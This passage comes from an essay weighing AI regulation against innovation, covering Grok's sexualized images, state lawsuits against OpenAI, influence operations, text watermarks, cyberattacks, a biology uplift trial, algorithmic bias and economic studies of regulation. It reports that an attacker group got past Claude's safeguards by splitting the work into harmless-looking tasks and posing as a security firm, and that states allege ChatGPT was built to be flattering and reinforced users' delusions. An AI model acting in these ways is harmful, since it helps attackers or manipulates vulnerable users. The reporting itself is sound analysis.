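Defenders of long trials reply that trials are slow because most candidate drugs fail. Suppose that 10 of every 100 candidates work, and that a short trial passes 90% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Regulators would then approve 9 useful drugs and 18 useless ones. If AI raised the number that work from 10 to 50, the same trial would pass 45 useful drugs and 10 useless ones.

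The case for shorter trials depends heavily on whether AI-designed drugs fail less often, and it is too early to know. Rentosertib is the first of Insilico's drugs to reach Phase 3. Amodei expects AI to make drugs safer and more effective, but his company sells AI to drug developers.

Regulators might have little evidence on which to judge rentosertib. Phase 2a split 71 patients among four groups, so only about 18 received the most promising dose, and only for 12 weeks. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver damage among the rare side effects. Earlier drug targets for the disease had not led to effective treatments. Insilico has already saved some time by skipping Phase 2b in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*.

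Many people diagnosed with the disease today will die before September 2030, and some would accept weaker evidence for a chance at the drug. Regulators could let them buy it while Phase 3 continues. But patients who can buy a drug have less reason to join a trial that may give them a placebo, so early approval could slow the study that would show whether the drug works.

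## The harms that rules aim to prevent: abuse, disinformation, cyberattack and bias

The case for rules against misuse starts from the claim that people would otherwise soon use AI to do serious harm. People have already done so with sexual deepfakes. The evidence of such harm is weaker for disinformation, and for cyberattacks it changes with each new model. Bias needs separate treatment because it appears when people use AI for good purposes, and correcting it can make the AI more useful.

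### Sexual deepfakes

An image generator can alter a photo of a real person so that they appear undressed or in a sexual pose. This used to take skill with editing software, but now it takes only a photo and a one-sentence request. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photos of women and children in this way. Grok posted the results publicly.

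Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that Grok shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, also counted images of men and children and estimated a total of about 3 million in 11 days (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time. In the sample, 12,995 images, or 65%, were sexualized (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*).

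With a sample that large, chance hardly affects the total. The estimate of 23,000 images of children is less certain because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make the true number a fifth higher or lower. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the nonprofit also did not examine the original photos or the users' requests. It therefore could not say how many of the people shown had consented. But even if only one image in ten showed a real person who had not consented, there would still be 300,000 such images in 11 days.

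The main American law on such images, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, but this duty began only in May 2026, four months after the Grok episode. The Act defines intimate images by nudity or sexual conduct, so many of the pictures in which Grok put women in bikinis would probably fall outside it.

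Removal also comes after other people have seen the picture, while a rule on the tool can work earlier. A European Union ban on AI tools built to make sexual deepfakes of people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *EU ban on AI tools that make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes takes effect* (2026).

Skeptics reply that determined abusers can still download an image model, but the Grok images came from a feature inside a popular app, and many of the people who used it might not have bothered to install anything. Digital-rights groups objected that people can file false requests under the Take It Down Act, and that a platform with 48 hours to respond may delete a lawful picture without checking. That would harm free speech more than science, education or medicine. Doctors, teachers and chemists have no use for a program that makes fake nude images of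 strangers, so a narrow ban on such programs would delay almost none of the benefits that critics of AI rules want to protect.

### Chatbots and vulnerable users

People are harder to protect from a chatbot that they use willingly. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and keep talking. They say the chatbot then reinforced some users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some people to hurt themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about these risks.

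OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted policies to cover the whole industry rather than one company. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that the company had launched a version for teenagers in August and also faces dozens of private suits. Florida had sued the company in June.

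Most of these allegations concern faults in the product rather than misuse, since a teenager who confides in a chatbot is not trying to harm anyone. If the states are right, a company may be able to fix such faults without withdrawing the product, for example by making the chatbot less flattering. The states also allege that a chatbot helped someone plan a shooting, which would be misuse.

Lawsuits can show that a harm occurred, but not how often. Suppose a million people in distress talk to a chatbot in a year, and it makes 1,000 of them worse but persuades 5,000 others to get help they would not have sought. The courts would hear about some of the 1,000 and almost none of the 5,000. If the company responded by refusing every conversation about distress, it would protect the 1,000 but no longer persuade the 5,000 to get help. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the people harmed could just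 as easily outnumber those helped. Friedman complained that drug regulators see the victims of bad approvals but not the victims of delay, and the same could be true of judges.

A company that fears large penalties may refuse anyway. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

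The states ask for changes to ChatGPT, stronger protections, penalties and damages. Some of their demands would also restrict the development of self-improving AI models until someone demonstrates that those models are aligned with human values. There may be good reasons for such a limit, but the harm of a chatbot flattering teenagers doesn't justify it, and the limit would affect research unrelated to companionship or children. A complaint about one use of AI would then have led to a rule on developing models, which would sacrifice far more of AI's benefits than a rule on that use.

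### Disinformation

AI can write propaganda in any language, invent people to sign it, and produce fake documents to support it. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign that did all of this.

The Russian operators ran a false research organization in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Yet much of what the center published appears to have been original work by its local staff.

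The operators' most successful deception hardly needed AI. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Polish outlet reported on one event, and a member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their bosses, and OpenAI found that in some of these reports they claimed credit for events they had not caused.

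The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

This fits what Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, argued in 2024 in KQED's *OpenAI Thwarts Influence Operations by Russia, China and Israel*. He said AI helps propagandists produce more text and better translations but does not solve their main problem, which is getting people to see it. Comments are easy to make but also easy to ignore, while a story in a real newspaper reaches readers who already trust the paper.

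But AI may now help with that problem as well. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that ChatGPT gave the Iranians prose that sounded authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that such an operation would have struggled far more a few years ago. On this view, the dull comments are the wrong measure of how useful AI is to influence operations.

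The evidence has a gap because OpenAI can report only on operators it caught using its own models. Its earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), notes that some operators use different models at different stages of their work. Requiring every company to look for such campaigns would close part of the gap. A rule limiting who may use a model would do less, since OpenAI already refuses service in Russia and the operators got around this with VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Editors might have stopped more of the Iranian articles by phoning their contributors than any AI law would have.

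### Labels and watermarks

The European Union's broadest measure against deceptive AI content is a rule in the AI Act that, since August 2, 2026, has required providers to put a machine-readable mark on generated text, images, audio and video. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to Notebookcheck. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me?*.

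Plain text can't carry a signed note about its origin, as a picture file can, so companies hide a statistical pattern in the choice of words. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. Normally a random number determines which one is used. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company instead uses a secret key combined with the last few words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

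A watermark is easier to detect in a longer passage. Suppose the key labels each possible next word heads or tails. A person who has never seen the key will pick heads about half the time, while a watermarked model might pick it 60% of the time. In a passage with 50 choices, the model produces about 30 heads, and a human would reach 30 by luck about one time in ten. With 1,000 choices, the model produces about 600 heads, which a human would almost never do.

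Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, objects to the whole scheme in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Lawmakers feared deepfakes that fool the public, and these have not become much of a problem.
2. A watermark shows only that AI was involved, and not whether it wrote the piece or tidied it.
3. Many people are hostile to any use of AI, and they will use the mark to accuse writers who used it sensibly.

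The rule would therefore mostly burden legitimate users. Masnick has no sympathy for people who are upset because they can no longer cheat.

The first premise is partly right. The Grok images did enormous harm, but not by fooling anyone, so a label saying "made with AI" would not have helped the women in them. The fake Russian documents are better evidence against Masnick, because officials had to deny some of the claims in them. But the documents came to light two months after the article and were a small part of one campaign.

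The second premise is correct, but it applies to some users much more than others. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, complained that the watermark would flag text that Claude had only proofread, which the Act exempts. Anthropic replied the next day that a proofread text contains too few of Claude's own words for the pattern to show. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a biologist who writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it will get the same mark as someone who had Claude fabricate the paper.

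Defenders of the rule answer that it requires less of people than critics suppose. Erz (2026), in *On AI Text Watermarking*, thinks many of the arguments rest on a misunderstanding of either what a watermark does or what the law is for. The duty to tell readers that text is AI-generated is much narrower than the duty to mark it. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text*, the duty to tell readers covers published text on matters of public interest, and lapses if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and takes legal responsibility for it. Anthropic's watermark contains nothing that could identify the user. Part of the burden comes from the company rather than the law, since Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide. Anthropic says it has no durable way yet to limit the watermark by region, which Masnick finds hard to believe.

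A more serious problem is that malicious users can strip the marks or choose a system that doesn't add any, as Paul Friedl, who supports regulating synthetic media, argues in Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026). Friedl also describes a "detection dilemma" in which it becomes easier to learn how to evade a detector as more people can use it. Restricting the detector to trusted users would help, but then ordinary readers could not check content themselves.

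That is roughly where they were in December. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who proposed this kind of watermark while working at OpenAI, was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective way to check for watermarks (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). Until people can check, the rule brings them little benefit, and Masnick's accusers can't use watermarks to support an accusation.

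Studies cited in RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) found that AI labels make readers who see them more skeptical of articles and less willing to share them. If readers distrust accurate articles as much as false ones, a clinic that labeled a correct vaccine leaflet as AI-written would lose some of its audience.

### Cyberattacks

An attacker usually has to find a flaw in someone's software, write a program that exploits it, and then search the victim's network for something worth stealing. AI can help with each step and can work on many targets at once.

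Until recently, AI companies saw mostly modest misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware. The company thought attackers were speeding up old methods rather than gaining new abilities. A month later, Anthropic reported a more worrying case, in which a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. Claude did 80–90% of the work, but only a few of the attacks succeeded, and it sometimes invented passwords that did not work.

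The group got past Claude's safeguards by dividing the job into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to be a security firm testing its clients' defenses. A real firm would have made much the same requests, so a rule against this kind of misuse would hinder much more legitimate work than a rule against sexual deepfakes would.

The models have improved since. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. If that is right, the model may at first help attackers more than defenders, because attackers can exploit known flaws that a hospital, for example, has not yet repaired, while defenders have to find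 a flaw before they can fix it.

Skeptics of strict rules conclude instead that defenders should get the best models quickly and repair their software before attackers catch up. This works only if defenders install the repairs. A rule that merely delayed such a model for everyone would also help only if defenders used the extra time to fix flaws, which would otherwise still be there when the model arrived.

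### Biological misuse

The risk from biological weapons is the hardest to measure, because an attack would be very rare and could be catastrophic. Researchers can't wait for examples, so they test whether AI helps people with the skills an attack would require.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks that together resemble making a virus. They randomly gave 77 participants access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

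The trial may have missed a real benefit from AI. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to succeed, but so few did that the comparison had little statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, though this difference could be due to chance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

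The result also does not show what later models can do. Participants used the leading models of summer 2025: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series. GPT-5 was released about two weeks before the study ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. The models participants used often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and newer ones may not. The researchers warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case. They also tested beginners, while a trained biologist can tell a good answer from a bad one and may gain more from the same model. But the researchers switched off the models' safety filters and supplied the laboratory and materials, so a real novice would have faced obstacles that the participants did not.

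Both camps should be careful with this trial, because it measures the benefit of AI along with the danger. It tested ordinary skills that students need for medical research. If AI barely helps beginners learn them, strict filters protect the public less than their supporters hope, but also deprive beginners of less. If a later trial finds a large effect, both the danger and the loss from blocking AI's help will have grown.

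### Bias

Bias can enter a system through a reasonable-looking decision. The best-known example is software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) worked out what had gone wrong in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*:

1. The hospital had a program of extra help, with limited places, for patients with complex illnesses.
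2. The software needed a number to stand for how much care a patient would need. Its makers chose the patient's future medical costs, which are easy to find in insurance records and usually higher for sicker people.
3. But hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients who were just as ill, partly because those patients had less access to care. With the same number of chronic illnesses, a Black patient cost about $1,800 a year less than a white one.
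4. The software predicted costs accurately, and therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients.

At the score that triggered automatic enrollment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that if equally sick patients had been equally likely to be enrolled, the Black share of those enrolled would have risen from 18% to 47%. The software did not use race, so a rule that only banned the use of race would not have changed its scores.

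The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to make the software predict a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone, which removed 84% of the bias. Nobody had to withdraw the software, and the change made it better at finding the sickest patients, which was its purpose.

Software that claims to detect AI writing had a similar flaw. Many early detectors measured how predictable each word was, because AI prose tends to be predictable, but so does prose by people with a small English vocabulary. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, while they judged essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary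 of the exam essays, the rate fell to 12%.

AI-text detectors have improved, and *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the best commercial one almost never flagged longer human-written passages. A low average error rate could still mask a higher one among non-native writers, who are a minority of most samples. Watermarks avoid this bias because predictable English written without AI matches the secret key no more often than other human writing does. But watermark detection does flag people who write in their own language and use AI to translate.

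Newer medical AI also shows bias. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and changed only the description of the patient. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich, and mental health assessments far more often for some patients described as gay or transgender. A doctor might make the same mistakes, so the study doesn't show that patients would do better without AI. But it is much easier to test a model for this bias than a doctor, because a model can be given the same case many times with only the patient's description changed.

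### Correcting bias and restricting misuse

These cases suggest that rules against bias are likely to sacrifice fewer of AI's benefits than rules against misuse. Bias is a flaw in the beneficial use itself. When the hospital software began to find the right patients, it became both fairer and more useful. Misuse often depends on the same ability as the beneficial use, so a rule against it may restrict both.

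Rules against bias are also easier to enforce. Regulators can find a company that makes hospital software, and the company wants to keep selling it, while an attacker can lie about who they are or switch to another model. Klowden and Tao's argument that strict rules mostly stop people with good purposes is therefore a much weaker objection to requiring tests for bias.

The ban on using AI to undress strangers in images restricts misuse and barely affects anyone else. But a rule against bias can do harm if it keeps a tool out of use until it works equally well for everyone. Suppose an AI scan reader finds 10 extra cancers per 10,000 patients in one group and 6 in another, because it learned from fewer images of the second group. A regulator who blocks it until the numbers match also denies the second group those 6 extra detections. If the reader instead misses some cancers in the second group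 that doctors would have caught alone, the regulator has a much better reason to block it, at least for that group. Regulators can distinguish these two cases if test results are reported for each group, but not from an overall average.

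## Does regulation slow innovation? The measured effects

Regulators can delay a finished product, such as an AI tool that reads medical scans, by keeping it off the market. Opponents of regulation usually also claim that rules stop companies from developing products in the first place. Economists have tested this claim by studying what companies did after a rule or a legal risk suddenly changed. They often find fewer new products or patents under the stricter rule, sometimes less than half as many, but hardly any of these studies concern AI.

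### How a rule can stop a product

Complying with a rule often costs small and large companies about the same amount. If compliance costs €200,000, a company that expects to earn €10 million from a product will go ahead, but one that expects €100,000 will not. Delays are also expensive for start-ups, which have to pay staff until they can sell something. When the law is unclear, cautious companies may drop products that it allows. If small firms leave the market as a result, their larger rivals gain. In *Regulating AI: Six Principles and Their Consequences*, the economist Jason Furman warns that rules can protect established companies from competition, and he is suspicious when technology giants ask for them.

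*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies on American medical device regulation. Getting a moderate-risk device through the FDA's 510(k) route cost them $24 million on average and delayed sales by ten months. Full premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, cost $75 million.

### Apps after the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It restricts what companies can do with personal data and lets regulators fine them up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is higher. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

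Developers also gave up on apps that people would have wanted, because they are bad at predicting which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate that users will eventually lose 32% of the value they get from apps beyond what they pay for them. That estimate leaves out most of what users gain in privacy.

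The GDPR covered any app that processed EU residents' data, wherever its maker was based, so the study had no obvious group of unaffected apps for comparison. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) argues that the study therefore probably overstates how many apps left because of the law. Google was removing outdated apps from its store at about the same time, and the total number on Apple's store hardly fell.

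The drop in new apps is harder to dismiss because it was about as large on Apple's store as on Google's. It began before the law took effect, which could mean developers were preparing for the law or the app market was slowing anyway. In a 2019 survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had already developed. So the law stopped some products, though probably fewer than the headline figures suggest.

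A two-person company with a tutoring app is in much the same position as these developers. The maker of a cancer detector differs from them because it already expects to spend heavily on testing and doesn't rely on advertising revenue.

### Medical devices moved to lighter rules

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, Class II devices usually need 510(k) clearance, and makers of Class I devices mostly just register. The agency sometimes moves a type of device to a less strict class. Rogers used difference-in-differences to compare these types with similar ones that weren't moved. If patents on a reclassified type rise from 8 to 20 a year while patents on similar types rise from 8 to 10, the estimated effect of the move is 12 minus 2, or 10 more patents a year.

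For 12 device types that moved from Class III to Class II, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, patents and FDA submissions for new devices rose by 140% to 315%. The number of companies submitting a device for the first time rose by 600%, from about one per device type every ten years to about seven. Companies with little experience of the FDA increased their submissions far more than experienced ones did, as one would expect if the old rules had mainly kept out newcomers.

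Moving devices from Class II to Class I had a smaller and less certain effect on patents. But the prices of outpatient procedures that used those devices fell by 32% when an AI model matched devices to procedures, and by less than half as much when human coders did the matching. Most studies of regulation measure only patents or product counts, but prices are closer to what patients notice.

More surprisingly, hospitalizations linked to the devices fell by 61% to 71% after moves to Class I. Rogers attributes this to lawsuits. In the 1990s, makers of many Class II devices could defend themselves in court by pointing to their FDA clearance, and they lost that defense when the FDA stopped reviewing the devices. Safety improved most at large companies, which can't easily escape damages by going bankrupt. Moves from Class III to Class II had no clear effect on safety overall, but the preferred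 comparison suggests a worrying rise in hospitalizations.

In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution accepts that a device's class can greatly affect patents and entry, but doubts the safety result. The FDA's database added reports from manufacturers only in 1996, shortly before many of the moves to Class I. Counts from earlier years are therefore low and may be a poor guide to what would have happened without those moves. Fiedler was discussing an earlier version of the paper, and Rogers has since added checks that adjust for how much people report and how often doctors use the devices. Fiedler also points out that the devices the FDA moved out of Class III were very different from those it left there.

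This study is the closest match to the dispute over AI scan readers. Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let some Class II software skip the 510(k), which is roughly what a move to Class I does. The study suggests that this would bring in more companies and more products. But Rogers also finds that reclassifying a device early, while engineers are still discovering how it fails, can raise safety risks. On average, moves became safe once a device type was about 30 years old for Class III and 63 years old for Class II. These ages are rough because they come from a straight line fitted to scattered results, but today's AI scan readers are far younger than 63 years. Rogers thinks earlier moves might be justified if small companies had to carry liability insurance, because insurers would then have a reason to check their products.

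### Fear of lawsuits

Without review before products are sold, injured patients have to rely on lawsuits, which can also slow innovation. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients instead sued DuPont, which had only supplied the polymer. Other suppliers saw that a small sale to an implant maker could bring an enormous lawsuit, and many stopped selling to the industry.

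*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studied medical implants other than jaw implants and breast implants, which had their own scandal. Patents on the implants studied fell by 36% compared with patents on other medical devices. American firms' implant patents also fell compared with those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant, and patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the value of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the harm from any injuries those devices might have caused.

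Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites this study to show that even the prospect of regulation could delay AI. But the harm to the implant makers came from lawsuits, and many critics of strict rules, including Bryan and Teodoridis, prefer lawsuits to advance review. So the study is also evidence against one of the main alternatives to regulation.

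AI has a similar supply chain. A small company that makes a diagnostic tool may rent its model from a large company that earns most of its money elsewhere. If patients could sue the large company over a missed tumor, it might forbid medical uses. A law could prevent this by making clear who is liable, as the 1998 law did.

Liability does not always have such a large effect. Two earlier studies found that higher liability went along with more research spending or more patents, perhaps because companies looked for safer designs. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examined 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Companies sued over one kind of device faced the lawsuits for about seven years on average, and during that time they were 40% less likely to submit a new device of that kind to the FDA. The effect did not spread to their other products and ended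 soon after the lawsuits did. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer. The implant case was probably worse because the lawsuits threatened suppliers that had little to gain from staying.

### French firms with 49 employees

Lawmakers often try to protect small firms by exempting them from regulations. In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up and fund a works council and create a health and safety committee, among other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen) found that the share of firms with patents drops sharply just below this threshold. When foreign demand for their products grew, French firms generally innovated more, but the response was much weaker among firms with just under 50 employees, for which growth would have brought the new duties.

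Aghion and colleagues estimate, using an economic model, that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, about as much as a 2.6% tax on profits would. The loss was confined to patents for small improvements, apparently because a firm that was going to cross the threshold wanted an invention big enough to make crossing worthwhile.

These were labor laws, so the 5.7% is little evidence about the effect of rules on AI products. The finding is more useful for designing exemptions. An AI law that exempts companies below a certain size may discourage some of them from growing past it, and lawmakers could reduce this effect by phasing in duties as companies grow. Small improvements also matter in medicine, as Epic's revised sepsis alarm showed.

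### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT, and the service returned on April 28 after OpenAI made changes. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues explain that this makes a good natural experiment because the regulator gave no warning and acted over personal data rather than economic conditions. Researchers could therefore compare Italian programmers with similar ones in countries where ChatGPT still worked, using records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

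Studies disagree about how much Italy's ChatGPT ban reduced productivity. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) measured output by how often Italians released finished software. It found that output fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered, while more Italians began using tools that get around such blocks. A later study by the same economists, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered 36,000 users. It found that without ChatGPT, experienced programmers got less done on routine tasks, but less experienced ones produced more and better code. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban and recovered afterwards.

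The 6.4% figure is the most useful of these for judging the whole month. Over about 20 working days, it equals roughly a day and a quarter of lost work per programmer. That is a real loss, but a modest one if the changes OpenAI made were worthwhile.

A longer ban on more AI tools could do much more damage. ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy blocked it, so few people had built their work around it. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for programmers, remained available. Many Italians could also get around the block, which a hospital would be unlikely to do. On the other hand, less experienced programmers gained during the ban, a result similar to the finding that Turkish pupils learned less with a plain chatbot, so a ban that protects learners may do some good.

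Washington University in St. Louis' *A cautionary tale* (2023) describes how Bertomeu and colleagues used changes in the relative value of Italian companies to estimate what losing ChatGPT to Italy's ban would cost them. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and in April 2023 nobody knew that the ban would last only a month.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not begun, so nobody can yet measure how they affect innovation. The figures people quote are forecasts. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organization takes money from technology companies, estimated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%.

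The estimate drew on a study that the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, had helped write for the European Commission. The study put the added cost at up to 17% of what a company invests in an AI system. Its researchers objected that this figure applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. If the true share is 10% and those systems cost about as much as others, an extra 17% on them adds only 1.7% to total AI spending. But the burden on medical and educational AI could still be heavy, because the Act treats much of it as high-risk. Both estimates predate the final text of the Act.

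Companies have held some AI products back from Europe, mostly because of laws that aren't specific to AI. Meta postponed its AI assistant there in 2024 after Ireland's data protection regulator objected to its plan to train AI on Europeans' posts, and launched it in March 2025. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones for several months and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The products Europeans had to wait for were general consumer products, and rivals were already on sale. The companies also had an interest in blaming laws they wanted changed.

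Furman says the EU's more extensive AI rules have slowed progress there. The study cited as evidence measured venture investment after the GDPR, so it shows at most that a privacy law discouraged investors. Furman also mentions America's deeper capital markets and its immigration, which could explain much of Europe's lag even if AI rules had no effect.

### Rules that may help innovation

Supporters of regulation reply that people won't use a technology they don't trust. Bloomberg Law's *We Need to Stop Pretending That AI Regulation Stifles Innovation* (2025), an opinion article by an executive at a privacy-software company, argues that privacy laws reassured the public and so helped sell health trackers and smart home devices. The article gives no measurements, and the executive's company benefits when companies have to comply with such laws.

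Aviation is a more popular example. According to Eguiluz and Laukyte, the chance of a fatal crash on each departure was 1 in 25,000 in the United States and Canada in 1959, and is now about 1 in 29 million in the United States and the EU. At the 1959 rate, someone who took 50 flights a year for 40 years would have had about a 1-in-13 chance of a fatal crash. Air travel could hardly have become an ordinary part of life at that level of risk.

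It is less clear how much of the improvement came from regulation. Safety rules became stricter over those decades, but engines, radar and pilot training also improved, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes. Rules probably helped by making every airline adopt what investigators learned from one airline's accident. Still, the figures can't separate these causes or show how the number of new aircraft designs changed. Regulation can also hold an industry back in one way while helping it in another. In 1978 Congress gave up control of American air fares and routes but kept the safety rules, and flying became cheaper and much more common.

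The medicines example has the same weakness. Eguiluz and Laukyte say the drug-testing laws passed after thalidomide laid the foundation of modern drug safety. The drug industry has grown since 1962, but this shows only that it could grow under the rules. Without them, it might have grown faster, as Peltzman believed, or it might have grown more slowly because doctors and patients lost faith in new drugs.

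Some restrictions may also push companies to find better methods. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which developed unusually efficient AI models after the United States limited exports of advanced chips to China. But nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with more chips, and efficiency was worth pursuing anyway because it saves money.

Better evidence comes from coronary stents, small tubes that hold open the arteries of the heart. A 2020 study by Grennan and Town, which Galasso and Luo cite as a positive case for stricter standards, found that demanding tests encouraged doctors to adopt new stents by easing doubts about their quality. Doctors can't judge a stent by looking at it, and hospitals have much the same problem when they buy AI scan readers. Required tests might therefore increase the use of good scan readers even if they reduced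 the number of products on sale. They would do less to increase the use of programming assistants, since programmers can check the code by running it.

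## Public backlash as a cause of delay

Premise 2 of the case against regulation covers public backlash as well as rules, because both can cause delay. A hospital can leave an approved tool unused because patients object, and a town can refuse a data center that a company wants for its next model. By late 2026 most Americans wanted AI development to slow down, and in November voters opposed data centers in almost every place that held a vote on them. There is much less evidence that this opposition has kept AI from patients or scientists.

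### Opinion in late 2026

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on September 20, 2026, 55% said slowing down AI development would be a good thing, and 13% said it would be a bad thing. Lange (2026) reports in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% thought its impact was positive.

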